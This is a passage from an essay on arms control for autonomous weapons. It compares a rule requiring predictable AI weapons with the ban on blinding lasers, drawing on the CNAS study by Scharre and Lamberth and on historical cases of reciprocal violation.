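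The ban on blinding lasers had advantages that a rule on predictable software would lack. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022) notes that armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up little of military value. Autonomous weapons may be much more valuable, especially when jamming cuts the link to a human operator. Blinding also leaves evidence that doctors can recognise. If a drone hits a civilian vessel, the wreck doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or a commander ordered the attack.

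The laser protocol also depends on a weapon's purpose, which its designers know. The expert group considered but rejected defining autonomous weapons by their purpose. The chair explained in the United Nations transcript that what matters is what a system can do. A software update may change what a learned weapon can do without changing anything an outsider can see.

A state can obey the laser ban by not designing such a weapon, but it may break a rule on predictability by accident, even if it wants to obey, because it doesn't know how its own system will behave in new conditions. Lamberth and Scharre's history suggests that an accidental breach can end restraint on both sides. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return,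 Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint collapsed.

James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If each side's drones sometimes break a rule by accident, and neither side can prove the violations were accidental, both may soon stop following the rule.

The comparison with lasers fits a simple ban better, such as the one the Red Cross wants on autonomous weapons that target people. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A state could comply by requiring a human to approve each attack on a person, without proving anything about a model's error rate. Cheating would be easy, since an outsider can't see whether anyone gave approval. A ban could still influence what armies buy and how they train,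 and officers or engineers who knew of a violation could report it.

A ban's success also depends on which states join. Rebecca Crootof, whose work the CNAS study draws on, argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it. A treaty without the United States and Russia would have this weakness, although it might still stigmatise the weapons. Whether an agreement is legally binding may matter less than the dispute in Geneva suggests. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether agreements succeed, and that states comply mainly because they fear their rivals will respond in kind. That fear can restrain a government only if the government thinks its rivals would notice a violation.
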